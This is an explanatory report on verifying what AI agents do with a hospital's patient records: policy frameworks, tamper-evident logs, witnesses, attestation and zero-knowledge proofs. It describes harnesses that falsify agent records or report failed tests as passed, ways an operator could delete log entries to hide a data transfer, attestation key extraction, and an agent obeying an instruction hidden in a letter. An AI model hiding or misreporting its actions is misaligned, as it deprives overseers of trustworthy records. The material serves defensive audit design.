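error if today is Day and Agent reads Record and not hospital says (Agent may read Record on Day).

H would issue a list of permitted reads each morning and omit any patient who had withdrawn. The patient who withdrew on day 12 would not be on the list for day 13, so u could no longer justify reading that record. The reads u made on earlier days would remain permitted. The scheme needs 30 agreements and 30 lists, but H and U could adopt all the agreements at the start. Esterhuyse and colleagues note that agents can settle agreements for a range of future times in one step.

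A withdrawal would still take up to a day to have any effect, or up to an hour if H issued hourly lists. The new rule would bind u's use of its old copies only if u recorded each use as an action.

### One definition for monitors and auditors

JustAct separates the rules for which actions are permitted from how those rules are enforced. In the 2024 version, Esterhuyse and colleagues describe two ways to enforce them. An access control mechanism can block an action that has no justification. Alternatively, a monitor or auditor can detect the violation and report it to an authority that responds later.

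H could use both. Its server could require a payload with every request, run the three tests and release the record only if the action passed. Each time u used a copy on U's server, it could log a payload, and an auditor could run the same tests on day 31. U would have one set of rules to follow for both H's server and the audit.

Different agents can also use different methods. Esterhuyse and colleagues expect well-meaning agents to check their own actions in advance, and cautious agents to demand proof from others before accepting their actions. Agents with little computing power could trust their partners and rely on auditors to punish violations. The methods create different incentives, however, because H can rely on a block, but with punishment H has to estimate how likely U is to risk it.

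The paper leaves these questions out of scope. Its prototype lets agents take prohibited actions and logs what they do, so that an auditor can find the violations afterwards. In the latest version, an agent that wants to read data must name an action it has taken whose effects include that read. The prototype checks this link and whether the action is sourced, but it does not require the action to be valid or to rest on a current agreement. It also does not impose fines, award compensation or repair damage. Agents could exclude an offender from future work or ignore its statements, but the experiments do not test whether this would deter violations.

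JustAct therefore gives prevention and audit a common standard, but it does not show how well either would work between organisations that distrust each other. If u sent 40 records to the labelling company and recorded this as an action, an auditor could show that this was a violation. H and U would need a separate way to decide what U owed.

### A patient count at a hospital

The case study reproduces BRANE, a system for processing medical data across organisations. BRANE belongs to the research project Enabling Personalised Interventions, which aimed to create digital models of patients to improve predictions about treatment. The case study involves two real Dutch partners in the project, the St. Antonius hospital and the research institute SURF, but their behaviour and the users are fictitious.

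In BRANE, each organisation keeps its own policy private and reveals only its decisions. The new version expresses BRANE's shared rules as an agreement in Slick. The main ones are:

- Only the agent that creates a task may define its inputs and outputs.
- Nobody may run a task before the tasks that produce its inputs.
- Whoever runs a task reads its inputs and writes its outputs.
- If an agent controls some data, others need its authorisation to read the data or anything derived from them.

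In the first scenario, an analyst called Amy wants to know how many patients the hospital has.

1. SURF states that it provides a function for counting entries.
2. Amy states a task, which is to apply SURF's function to the hospital's patient data and store the result as "num-patients".
3. The hospital states that it provides the patient data and controls them.
4. The hospital decides to run Amy's task itself, because the work is small and the data are very sensitive. It states that it will do so and authorises itself to read the data. It then acts, with a payload that contains the agreement and the four statements made so far by SURF, Amy and the hospital.
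5. Amy states that she will read the result. The number is derived from the patient data, so the hospital controls it too. Without the hospital's authorisation, Amy's payload would imply "error". She could act anyway, but everyone who saw the action would recognise it as a violation, so she waits.
6. The hospital decides that the number reveals nothing sensitive and authorises Amy to read it. She adds this statement to her payload and acts.

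Everyone who sees these payloads can confirm that both actions were permitted. The hospital does not have to disclose why it considered the number harmless.

### A useless claim of control

Before the hospital runs the task, a troublemaker called Dan states that he also controls the patient data. His statement is valid, and he breaks no rule by making it. If Amy or the hospital included it in a payload, they would need Dan's authorisation as well, but they leave it out, so it has no effect.

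The hospital's claim of control works because it is in the same statement that defines the data set, and nobody can justify using the data without that definition. If the hospital had claimed control in a separate statement, Amy could have ignored it, just as she ignored Dan's. H should therefore put its restrictions either in the agreement or in a statement that u needs for its justifications. A general announcement that "u must not share the records" would not be enough.

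Other scenarios show how organisations can divide or delegate control. In one, Bob, a bookkeeper, wants to count the patients who have consented to the use of their data, and supplies his own program to select them. The hospital does not want to run an unfamiliar program on its computers, so it authorises SURF to run it, and SURF accepts the risk. The hospital then counts the selected entries itself and lets Bob read the total.

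Later, the hospital states that it highly trusts SURF, that it also trusts any agent SURF describes as highly trusted, and that trusted agents may read its data. SURF can now justify reading the patient data without asking the hospital each time. This saves the hospital work and lets SURF continue if the hospital's system fails. SURF can also bring in agents the hospital has never assessed.

### Changing the agreement and stopping the system

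The participants eventually find two faults in the agreement. SURF regrets providing its counting function without conditions, and to control the patient data, the hospital must also approve every use of the count. The participants negotiate outside the system and adopt a second agreement, which gives SURF a say over its function and lets an agent declare that derived data is not sensitive. The hospital declares this about "num-patients", and others can then use the number without asking.

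Amy's earlier actions remain permitted because she relied on the first agreement while it was in force. Agents have to name the second agreement for new actions. H and U could use the same method if a new law changed the conditions for research halfway through the 30 days.

An administrator then suspects that Dan has obtained sensitive data through a flaw in the data store, and withdraws all agreements. Every permitted action needs a current agreement, so any action is now a violation. The suspicion turns out to be false, and the administrator restores the second agreement.

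The paper calls this pause "breaking the glass", a term hospitals use for an emergency override that grants access. The pause instead withdraws permission, and could obstruct a doctor who needed a record urgently. If H suspected only u, adopting an agreement with the added rule "error if actor u" would be better, because other agents could continue. Both measures work by changing what is permitted, so in a system that only logs violations, a disobedient agent could keep reading during the pause.

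### What the proofs and the prototype cover

The latest version of JustAct includes definitions and theorems written for Rocq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The theorems show that permissions are permanent, and that in the case study's design a program can always decide whether an action was permitted. They also show that agents in this design hold only statements that the named authors really made.

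The proofs assume, but do not define, a function that calculates which facts follow from a Slick policy. The real function is part of a separate program written in Rust. The program that reads Slick text and the system that runs the agents are also written in Rust. The Rust code follows the same definitions, but Rocq has not checked it, so an error in the Slick interpreter could lead an auditor to the wrong verdict even though the theorems are correct. The researchers hope to bring the specification and the program together in future.

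The prototype also runs on a single machine. Each agent sees only the statements it has made or received, as it would in a real network, but all statements and data are in shared memory, and all agents learn of a new agreement at the same moment. In the 2025 version, Esterhuyse and colleagues give the power to change agreements to one agent, called "consortium", which represents the consensus of the others. H and U would have to decide who held that power and how each could be sure that the other had adopted the same agreement.

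Statements would be easier to distribute than agreements. An agent can rely on a signed statement however late it arrives, and a missing statement can only prevent an action. One option for agreements is a distributed ledger, a record that several organisations maintain together, such as a blockchain. Esterhuyse and colleagues consider ledgers unsuitable for statements in general, because statements need not reach every agent in the same order and some are private.

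The 2025 version reports how long each of the five scenarios took, averaged over ten runs:

| Scenario | Mean time in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Amy's patient count | 1.26 |
| Bob's count of consenting patients | 0.91 |
| Both counts at the same time | 2.04 |
| Delegation and shared policies | 1.00 |
| Changing the agreement | 0.80 |

The times include the agents' policy evaluation and the logging of their actions, but not network communication. They are short enough to suggest that checking small payloads would not slow H's server noticeably. They do not show how the system would cope with 500 patients, or with agents that had to work out a justification for themselves. Each agent in the experiment followed a script that specified which facts to wait for and how to respond.

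### Finding a justification

An agent may have many statements and not know which combination will permit its action. Twenty statements allow 2²⁰, or over a million, possible selections. The agent cannot include every statement it has received, because one extra statement can make the payload invalid, as Dan's claim would have done. It may also need a statement that nobody has made yet, and must then work out whom to ask.

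Esterhuyse and colleagues acknowledge this cost but do not measure it. They propose using existing programs for solving logical search problems, and note that a more restricted policy language makes the search easier. A well-designed agreement can also help. In the case study, only the creator of a task can define its inputs, so an agent that wants to run one of Amy's tasks knows it needs a statement from Amy.

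The check does not depend on how the agent found its payload. If u were built on a language model, the model could propose a selection of statements and the Slick interpreter could test that selection before u acted. A bad proposal would waste time but would not make a prohibited action permitted.

An agent that finds no justification can comply by doing nothing. This protects H from unjustified reads, but u might also give up on useful research that the policies allow.

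### Duties with a deadline

JustAct always permits agents to do nothing, so it cannot express H's deletion rule. If u leaves the records on U's disk after day 30, there is no action for an auditor to judge. The audit logic handles this better, because an agent can log a promise to delete a record by a certain day and the auditor can check whether it did.

JustAct can make one action a condition of another. In the case study, agents must obtain authorisation before they process certain data. Before permitting further reads, H could likewise require evidence that u had deleted the old records. This would pressure U only if U wanted more data from H. U's own statement that it had deleted the records would not be strong evidence, so the agreement might have to require a statement from an independent inspector.

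A variant of JustAct with real obligations is under development. It would keep a list of each agent's duties, and actions could add duties or remove them. It would also need a way to avoid punishing agents for duties they had not heard of, since an agent in JustAct may know only some of the statements. The researchers expect strict deadlines to remain difficult, because an agent may need a long time to find a permitted way to fulfil its duty. They therefore consider JustAct unsuitable for systems that must respond within a fixed time.

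### Statements that reveal private information

Policies can contain sensitive facts. In the case study, the hospital issues a statement that lists three patients (Billy, Wally and Berty) and requires their consent for the use of certain data. It sends the statement only to agents it trusts, including SURF.

SURF has to read the statement to know whether its action is permitted, and so learns that the three are patients at the hospital. Esterhuyse and colleagues call this a lack of privacy from the actor. An auditor usually has to read the statement too. The hospital could replace the names with a single fact, such as "the patients have given sufficient consent", and keep the individual forms elsewhere. SURF would learn less, but an auditor who saw only the payload could not check whether the patients had consented. A trusted intermediary or a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim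 is true without revealing the evidence, might avoid this trade-off, but the prototype includes neither.

JustAct also has no rules about who may forward a statement. SURF could send the list of patients to Dan and still count as compliant, because forwarding a statement is not an action. Within the framework, the hospital can protect itself only by choosing recipients carefully. This gap would be strange for H, because u could pass on a statement that identified a patient even though the policy forbade it to pass on the patient's record. The researchers want to add rules for communication, but do not yet know how to do so without giving agents too much to check.

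### What a payload leaves out

Esterhuyse and colleagues point out that their policies identify data only by name. Once the hospital has declared "num-patients" insensitive, that label applies to whatever is stored under the name. A faulty or dishonest program could write 40 complete records there instead of a number, and an agent could then justify reading them. Someone would have to inspect the program or its output to notice.

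The framework also relies on agents being unable to hide their actions. The prototype can ensure this because all the data are in one store, which handles and logs every request. But if an agent read an old copy on U's server without recording the read, an auditor would have no payload to check.

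## Whether the records can be trusted

An audit of U's agent relies largely on a log that U itself keeps. Cryptography can stop U from secretly changing the log afterwards, but making U write a complete and truthful log is much harder and usually requires someone else to keep a record too.

### A log with three entries

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short number, called a hash. In practice, nobody can find two texts with the same hash. In a hash-chained log, each new hash covers both the new entry and the previous hash:

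xₖ = hash(xₖ₋₁ ‖ eₖ).

Here eₖ is entry k, xₖ is its hash, ‖ means "joined to", and x₀ is a fixed starting value.

| k | Entry | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 3: read record 217 | x₁ = hash(x₀ ‖ e₁) |
| 2 | Day 15: sent record 217 to a labelling company | x₂ = hash(x₁ ‖ e₂) |
| 3 | Day 30: deleted record 217 | x₃ = hash(x₂ ‖ e₃) |

Suppose U removes entry 2 to hide the transfer. Entry 3 now follows entry 1, but hash(x₁ ‖ e₃) does not equal x₃, so an auditor who recalculates the chain will notice. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test of five kinds of tampering, including deleting, reordering and forging entries. The check detected all 500 attempts on logs of ten entries.

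The attacker in that test did not know the secret key used to calculate the hashes. U would know its own key, so it could delete entry 2, recalculate the last hash and present a valid chain of two entries. It could also delete entries from the end of the log, because no later hash depends on them. Such changes can therefore be detected only if someone else holds a hash from the chain. If U signed its latest hash and sent it to H every evening, it could secretly rewrite only the entries made since the last hash it sent.

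U could also deposit its hashes in a transparency log, an append-only log that many parties can inspect and that issues a signed receipt for each entry. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for sealing the records of agent runs, traces the technique from linked timestamps to Certificate Transparency, which applies it across the internet. These logs arrange their hashes in a tree, so proving that a particular entry is in a log of a million takes only about 20 hashes. However, *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if an organisation runs the append-only log itself, others still have to trust that organisation.

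### Missing and false entries

Suppose U's agent never logs the transfer on day 15. The log then has two entries, and every hash and receipt is genuine. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no audit based only on such a log can confirm compliance. The proof compares two possible histories. In one, the agent reads record 217 and deletes it. In the other, it also sends the record to the company without logging it. The auditor sees the same log either way, so must reach the same verdict. "Compliant" would be wrong in one history and "violation" in the other, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable".

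Proving a violation takes less evidence than confirming compliance. An auditor can prove a violation with an authenticated record of one transfer and a complete list of permissions that does not cover it, no matter how many other records are missing. To confirm compliance, the auditor needs independent records that would have revealed any violation.

A log can also be false from the start. The software that runs a language model's tool calls, called a harness, usually also writes the record of what happened. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the record of a coding harness called aider and made the harness falsify its record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

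### How PeerReview uses witnesses

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, addressed part of this problem for computers run by organisations that do not trust one another. Each participant keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives, and other participants act as its witnesses. If H and U used PeerReview, it would work as follows:

1. **Commitment.** Before U's agent sends a message, it logs the message and attaches a signed copy of its latest hash. The recipient checks the signature, logs the message and returns a signed hash of its own. Each side now has evidence that the other logged the exchange.
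2. **Consistency.** Recipients forward these signed hashes to U's witnesses, who ask U for the matching part of its log. If U keeps one log for H and another for everyone else, no single chain can contain all the hashes it has signed.
3. **Replay.** A witness starts a reference copy of U's software from a saved state, feeds it the logged inputs and compares its outputs with those in the log. Any difference proves that U's software did not behave as it should.
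4. **Challenge.** If U does not respond, the witnesses mark it as suspected. Others can refuse to deal with it until it answers.
5. **Sharing evidence.** Every participant can fetch the evidence against U and check it independently.

PeerReview gives two guarantees. First, if a fault affects a message that reaches an honest participant, directly or through others, all honest participants eventually expose or permanently suspect the offender or an accomplice. Second, honest participants never expose or permanently suspect one another. The first guarantee requires at least one honest party among U and its witnesses. Both require that signatures are unforgeable, that messages between honest participants eventually arrive and that the software is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same outputs.

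The researchers measured the cost on three systems, two of which appear here:

| Measurement | Without PeerReview | With PeerReview |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest request to a file server | 0.08 ms | 1.6 ms |
| File server's capacity, two witnesses per server | full | about one third |
| Traffic per computer in an email system, five witnesses | 18.0 kbit/s | 80.5 kbit/s |

Signatures cause most of the delay. This would hardly matter between H and U, because internet messages take much longer. Capacity fell because each server also replayed the work of two others to check it. When requests came in short bursts, the servers could postpone these checks and regain almost their full capacity.

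PeerReview cannot detect a fault that never affects a message to an honest participant, such as copying record 217 between two of U's disks. If U's agent sends the record to an honest company, that company will hold proof of the transfer, but a company that agrees to hide the transfer can leave the message out of its own log and withhold U's signed hash.

Witnesses also see a great deal, so Haeberlen and colleagues advise keeping readable private information out of the part of the system that PeerReview checks. Following this advice would exclude most of what U's agent reads. H already has the patients' records, so it could act as the witness, but it might also see U's unrelated research.

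### Agents that do not repeat themselves

Replay works badly for an agent built on a language model. The model normally chooses each word partly by chance, so a reference copy given the same record may write a different summary or call a different tool. PeerReview would treat the difference as proof of a fault and expose an honest agent.

Developers can remove some of this variation. Haeberlen and colleagues recorded the starting value, or seed, of a program's random-number generator so that a witness could reproduce the program's choices. A later system, CSAR, logged random choices as well as inputs. *AUDITA* (2026), a design for tracing harm in multi-agent systems, builds on CSAR and records the seed and a hash identifying the model.

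These fields help only if the witness can run exactly the same model. A commercial provider may not release its model, and may withdraw it before the audit. Even with the same model and seed, the hardware may carry out calculations in a different order and produce slightly different results. If this changes one word of the output, the agent can then take different steps.

Another option is to log the model's replies as inputs and replay only the ordinary software around it. This would show whether the software carried out the model's requests correctly, but not whether the model really made them.

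An auditor can also work without replay. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest that, where a system has formal rules, auditors could check its log directly against them. This suits H, which needs to know only whether the agent was allowed to open record 217, not whether the model would open it again. The permission tests in JustAct work this way.

### A second record outside the agent's software

Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Records also lose information without bad intent. When a model sent several tool calls at once, the coding harness SWE-agent rejected the model's reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar omission occurred in 19 of 28 runs with one model.

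Careful reading did not reliably detect altered records. When the researchers changed one detail in each of 115 records, the best AI reader caught 49% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Panels of three people caught 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

The researchers therefore built a separate ledger outside the harness. It logs every message between the harness and the model, every process that starts and every file that changes. A program then compares the ledger with the harness's record. Anything found only in the ledger was omitted from the record, and anything found only in the record was invented or altered.

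With rules fixed before the runs, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. It raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, although in 15 of them it found calls that SWE-agent had really dropped. In an earlier test, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records under the rules written in advance. The researchers reduced the 37 to one only by adding exceptions after seeing the records.

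They also tested a harness that reported failed software tests to the model as passed. The ledger recorded the messages containing the false result, but it also recorded the test program's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded. The exit code revealed the false report in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

These experiments assume that whoever runs the ledger is honest. In the example U would run it, so H would have two records, both from the party it suspects. The model's provider could supply an outside copy, and for 708 model calls the provider's stored copies matched the ledger exactly. If U used an outside provider, H could ask for the same comparison, but the provider would then hold any patient data the agent had put in its prompts. The provider's copies also wouldn't show whether another program at U had opened the patient records without using the model.

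### Receipts from the other party

H's own server can log every record it releases and require U's agent to sign each request. U then cannot deny a request it signed, and H cannot invent a request from U. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across organisations, likewise has the organisation receiving a request keep a signed, hash-chained log of the actions it allows. Signatures protect against denial only while the signing key is safe, because anyone who steals U's key can send requests that look like U's.

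A gateway that all outgoing messages must pass through can provide the second record. In Zhao's invented example, the signed log of a firm's agent lists three external emails with attachments and passes every cryptographic check, but the mail gateway recorded four. The gateway's record proves that the fourth email was sent. The auditor must still find out who sent it, because a person may have used the agent's account.

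Zhao assumes that the agent's team does not control the gateway. A gateway run by a separate department at U would not be enough for H, because the university as a whole might want to hide a leak. No receipt exists for an act that involves only one party, such as copying a file to another disk or failing to delete it.

### Evidence from hardware

Remote attestation could help with acts inside U's server. A security chip or processor calculates a hash of the software it loads and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. H can compare this hash with that of an approved version of the agent and its logger. H could also encrypt the records and release the decryption key only to a machine that passes the check.

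*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, uses attestation and transparency logs. Attestation ties a record to the software and configuration that produced it, while a transparency receipt proves that the record existed when the log accepted it. A record can have both an attestation and a receipt. If a machine cannot provide attestation, the log can note that.

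Attestation requires H to trust the chip's manufacturer, the party that checks the signed statements, and the approved software. If the software contains a flaw, the hardware will correctly attest to the flawed version. An attack that changes the program after it has loaded may leave the hash unchanged. An approved agent can still follow a malicious instruction hidden in a patient's letter.

The keys are also vulnerable. In 2018, researchers discovered the Foreshadow flaw in Intel processors and exploited it to extract a key that the chips used to sign attestations. With such a key, U could make an unapproved program look approved. In 2025, researchers extracted keys from newer Intel systems with an attack called TEE.fail, which uses inexpensive equipment attached to the memory. This attack requires physical access to the machine, which U has.

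### What a log must contain

Even a complete and truthful log may leave out the fact that decides the case. Butin, Chicote and Le Métayer, in *Log Design for Accountability*, give the example of a bank that must send a customer two letters: the PIN for a new card, due by 28 May, and a notice that the card is ready, due by 30 May. The log shows that the bank sent a letter on 26 May, but not which one. On 29 May, an auditor cannot tell whether the bank has complied. If it sent the PIN, it still has a day to send the notice, but if it sent the notice, the PIN is late. The researchers propose giving each duty a number and recording that number with the action that fulfils it.

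In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) state the general rule that a log cannot show whether an agent complied with a policy if the policy depends on a field missing from every relevant entry, however many events the log records. For example, a log might show that an agent queried a database but not what data it requested.

For H's four rules, a log would need at least the following:

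| Rule | Necessary details | Possible source besides U |
|---|---|---|
| Read only the 500 records | Agent, record and permission | H's server, for reads from H |
| Read nothing after day 30 | Agent, record and time | H's server, or an attested monitor for copies at U |
| Pass nothing on | Recipient and data sent | The recipient or an independent gateway |
| Delete every copy | Location of each copy and time of deletion | An inspector or attested storage software |

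Current standards work does not yet require all of this. The IETF working group's successor to the draft by Kasselman and colleagues lists seven minimum fields for an audit record. Zhao notes that these fields include the requested action but not the details that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. An auditor could see that U's agent sent an email without learning whether it went to a colleague or to the labelling company.

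Butin and colleagues also recommend that lawyers and managers help design the log, because its contents depend on what each party is responsible for. For example, a bank's own log may be enough if the bank must only try to send a text message, but if it must make sure that the message arrives, the log also needs evidence from the phone company. The log must also record the reason for any emergency access and, for rules that software cannot judge, link to instructions for a human auditor.

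### Why U should not log everything

A log that included the full text of every record would be another copy of the patients' data. Butin and colleagues argue that it would conflict with data minimisation, the principle that organisations should keep only the personal data they need. Attackers could steal the log, and an auditor investigating one patient's complaint might see other patients' information. Investigators of an unforeseen attack may have reason to keep as much as possible, but auditors checking compliance with known rules need only the facts those rules mention.

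One solution is to log categories of data instead of the values. Butin, Demirel and Buchmann's *Formal Policy-based Provenance Audit* describes a separate log for each patient, which records events such as acquiring, using, exporting and removing data. When a hospital sends data to a research institute, the entry might list "treatment" and "status" but not the diagnosis. An auditor can then check that data was deleted on time and sent only to permitted recipients, without reading the medical details. The method assumes that the log is complete, and a person still has to judge whether the stated purpose was genuine.

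Another solution, used in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, is to store a hash of each tool call's details instead of the details themselves. An auditor who later obtains the details can check them against the hash, but cannot work out an email's recipient from the hash alone. However, hashes give limited secrecy when there are few possible values. If an entry contained only a hash of the record number, anyone with the list of 500 numbers could hash each one and find the match. To prevent this, U would have to add a secret random value to the record number before hashing it.

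Deletion causes a further conflict, because an append-only log cannot drop an entry about a patient who withdraws. U could keep the personal details elsewhere and put only their hashes in the log. Deleting the details and the random values would protect the patient, but an auditor could no longer check those entries. H and U would therefore need to agree on how long to keep the details after day 30.

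### What agents record in late 2026

MCP does not provide an audit trail by default. In *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* (September 2026), Duraphe credits the protocol with better access control but criticises its lack of built-in standards for tracing and logging. The gap affects many systems, since developers download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

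The July revision of the Model Context Protocol deprecated the protocol's logging feature, which will keep working for at least a year. A post about the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026) directs developers to general tools such as OpenTelemetry, a common format for monitoring software. The revision also removed session numbers, so auditors can no longer use them to group an agent's requests. But it fixed the names of the fields that carry a trace identifier, a label that can follow a request from U's agent through H's server to any further services. H and U could use this label to match their entries, but it does not determine what each of them records or stop either from altering its records.

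When an action spans two companies, each may hold only part of the trace. Nian and colleagues add that people often copy an agent's output into emails or reports, which removes the information about its origin. They describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, so an auditor can later work out which agent wrote each passage. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed about 82 to 87% of text fragments correctly. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, it attributed only 22 to 24% correctly, compared with at most 4% for the alternatives. The method can suggest which agent wrote a leaked summary but cannot show whether that agent had permission to share it.

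Better logging need not slow agents down much. Aegis checks tool calls before they run and writes signed, hash-chained records. In tests reported by Nian and colleagues, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, whereas a language model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond. The records identify the agent that made the call but not the full chain of people and agents behind it.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose to fill this gap by having each user, agent and service record its own part under a shared identifier. Separate records would cover conversations, actions, delegations and changes in permission, so an auditor could follow a request from a researcher at U through several agents to H's server. Their draft dates from May 2026 and was set to expire on 19 November.

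Two individual drafts at the IETF set more ambitious goals. One calls for evidence that reveals omissions and that outsiders can verify without the agent operator's cooperation. The other, the *VAP Framework* (2026), combines signatures, attestation and transparency logs to produce "provably complete" audit trails. Zhao's proof shows that signatures and receipts for the entries U chooses to submit cannot make U's log complete, so H would also need an independent record of each kind of act that its policy restricts.

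## Who is able to judge compliance

Even if the log of U's agent is complete and true, somebody still has to compare it with H's policy on day 31 and reach a verdict that H, U and the patients will accept. In JustAct, everyone who runs the permission tests on the same payload gets the same answer. But a judge first needs access to the payload, and somebody has to decide what the policy's terms mean. A judge with something to gain may also misreport the result.

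### Five possible judges

U could audit its own agent, or H could audit it as the other party to the agreement. They could also share an outside auditor, leave the judgement to a public authority, or publish enough evidence for anyone to check.

| Judge | What it can see | What it stands to gain | Who could repeat its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | The agent's full log, U's staff list and the purpose of the work | No penalty if it finds no violation | Anyone to whom U discloses the evidence |
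| H | Its own server's log and consent register, but only what U discloses about U | A payment, or an excuse for its own mistakes | U, if H discloses the consent data |
| Shared auditor | Whatever H and U both open to it | More work from whoever hires it | Another auditor with the same access |
| Public authority | Whatever the law lets it demand | No fee from either side, but perhaps less work if it finds nothing | A court or another official with the same powers |
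| Anyone | Only what H and U publish | Usually nothing | Everyone |

U can check its agent every day and correct mistakes early, but H has little reason to accept U's word that nothing went wrong. H could also have an interest in the outcome. If its clerk entered a patient's withdrawal a week late, H would benefit from a finding that U's agent had ignored the withdrawal.

Neither H nor U knows all the relevant facts. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tests agents on 120 cases in which the right decision depends on information the model doesn't have, such as whether a file is restricted to the personnel department or whether a contact is still active. An auditor who read only the agent's log would have the same difficulty. The log might show that U's agent sent a table to a Dr Smith, while only U's staff list shows that she left the university in June. For another action,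 the decisive fact might be in H's consent register.

A shared auditor could combine the two sources, if the law allows. In the vaccination example of Kampik and colleagues, information about who is available for an appointment comes from several places, and privacy prevents anyone from holding it centrally. A public authority may have the power to demand such information but not the staff to examine it. The pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, which oversees about 20,000 plants, relies partly on private auditors (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

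Letting anyone check compliance would require the least trust, because a doubter could repeat the check. But H and U would have to publish the evidence, which concerns patients.

### Proving consent without naming the patient

Suppose an auditor asks U to justify reading record 217, and U presents a consent form for a breast cancer study, signed by a woman called Pam. The auditor now knows that U had permission, but also that Pam is a patient at H and probably has cancer. If U replaced her name with a number, the auditor could not tell whether the right person had signed.

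As one solution, Esterhuyse and colleagues suggest an auditor whom the hospital trusts to keep its statements secret and whom the other agents trust to judge accurately. Pam's details then reach only one more person, the auditor. Everyone else learns only the verdict and has to take it on trust. The main drawback is the time the auditor has to spend.

A program could take the auditor's place. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory the machine's owner cannot read or alter. H and U would agree on a checking program and use remote attestation to confirm that the protected area was running it. Each would then send encrypted evidence to the program, which would output only "permitted" or "not permitted". *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a similar procedure for testing AI models. An auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and data, the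 developer loads its encrypted model, and the result and the attestation go into a public transparency log. The procedure keeps the model private, but all parties have to trust the hardware maker.

This protection now causes little slowdown, even when the checking program is a large language model. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models with and without it on the same machine. Protection reduced the work done per second by about 1–3% on well-configured systems and 30–40% on badly configured ones. Asad and Grunseid work for a vendor, Confidential.ai, and measured only speed, not resistance to attack. A survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), reports a performance loss of under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. It adds that designers kept the loss this small partly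 by giving up resistance to physical attacks. H should therefore prefer a machine in a data centre that U does not control.

The remaining option needs neither an intermediary nor special hardware. In a zero-knowledge proof, U would show that it knows a consent form w and a signature s such that

P(x, w) = permit and Verify(w, s, K) = true,

without revealing w or s. Here P is the policy, x is public information such as the date, and K is the public key for checking H's signatures. The auditor learns that a valid form exists, but not whose it is.

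In *Prezta*, Wei, Borisov and colleagues (2026) built a system that produces proofs of permission for policies written in XACML. They designed it for industrial equipment, such as relays in electrical substations, that has too little computing power to evaluate complex policies. The requester runs the policy on its own computer and generates a proof that it ran the right policy and got the answer "permit". The equipment checks only the proof. The system handled 323 of 389 test policies. Each proof took about 14 or 28 seconds to generate on a cloud machine with 16 virtual processors, and about 15 milliseconds to check.

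U would need almost four hours to generate proofs for 500 reads at 28 seconds each, but the auditor could check them all in under eight seconds. The short checking time partly answers a concern of Esterhuyse and colleagues, who expect cryptography to add work to auditing, where extra work is least welcome. Simpler proofs take much less time to generate. The prototype in *Privacy-Preserving Compliance on Public Ledgers via Selective Disclosure Authorization Schemes* (2026) prepared and generated a proof in less than a fifth of a second in a laptop's web browser.

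Prezta would not yet protect Pam fully. Wei and colleagues use the technique to prove that the policy ran correctly, not to hide the request, so the requested resource, the time and the requester's network address remain public. An auditor would still see that someone had asked for record 217. Withdrawing consent must also invalidate earlier proofs, so that one from day 3 does not work on day 13. The browser prototype deletes the access record when a user withdraws consent, but a production version would need a further mechanism to stop an old proof from restoring access.

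A proof of permission also does not show what the agent did next. In *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026), the proof shows that the agent had authority for a request, and separate evidence has to show which action it carried out.

Even a bare verdict can reveal confidential information. An auditor who could ask about named people one at a time would learn from each verdict of "permitted" that the person had consented and was therefore a patient. H could prevent this by allowing only a single verdict on the whole log. U would then know that at least one of its agent's actions was a violation, but not which.

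### Rules that need interpretation

Software can check whether a date falls within the 30 days or whether record 217 is on the list of 500. It can also check whether U's agent sent something outside U, once H and U have defined "outside". They could define it, for instance, as any address not in U's staff directory. Under that definition, a researcher who works for both U and a drug company counts as inside.

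No definition of this kind will settle whether a use was "for research purposes" or whether U's security was "appropriate". Legal theorists call such terms open-textured, and Esterhuyse and colleagues explain that drafters leave them vague on purpose so that someone such as a judge can interpret them when a dispute arises. This helps H, which cannot foresee every use of its records. Suppose U's agent uses them to develop a program that predicts which patients will return to hospital, and U publishes a paper about the program and later licenses it to a company. One judge might call the whole project research, while another might decide that it became commercial when U began negotiating the licence.

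H could narrow the question by listing approved project numbers. A program could then check which project the agent named, but not whether the agent really used the records for it. Alternatively, H and U could give the decision to a body they both accept. In JustAct, their agreement could contain this rule:

error if Agent uses Record for Task and not ethics-committee says (Task is research).

The committee interprets "research" before the agent acts, and any auditor can check that the committee approved the task. But the committee approves only a description of the task, so somebody still has to compare that description with what U did.

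*Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) tests chatbots that have to follow several of an organisation's rules at once, and reports that even strong human annotators had difficulty judging the answers. Two honest auditors could therefore reach different verdicts on the same record. H and U can agree in advance whose interpretation counts and require written reasons, but repeated judgements will still agree less reliably than repeated checks of a date.

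### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

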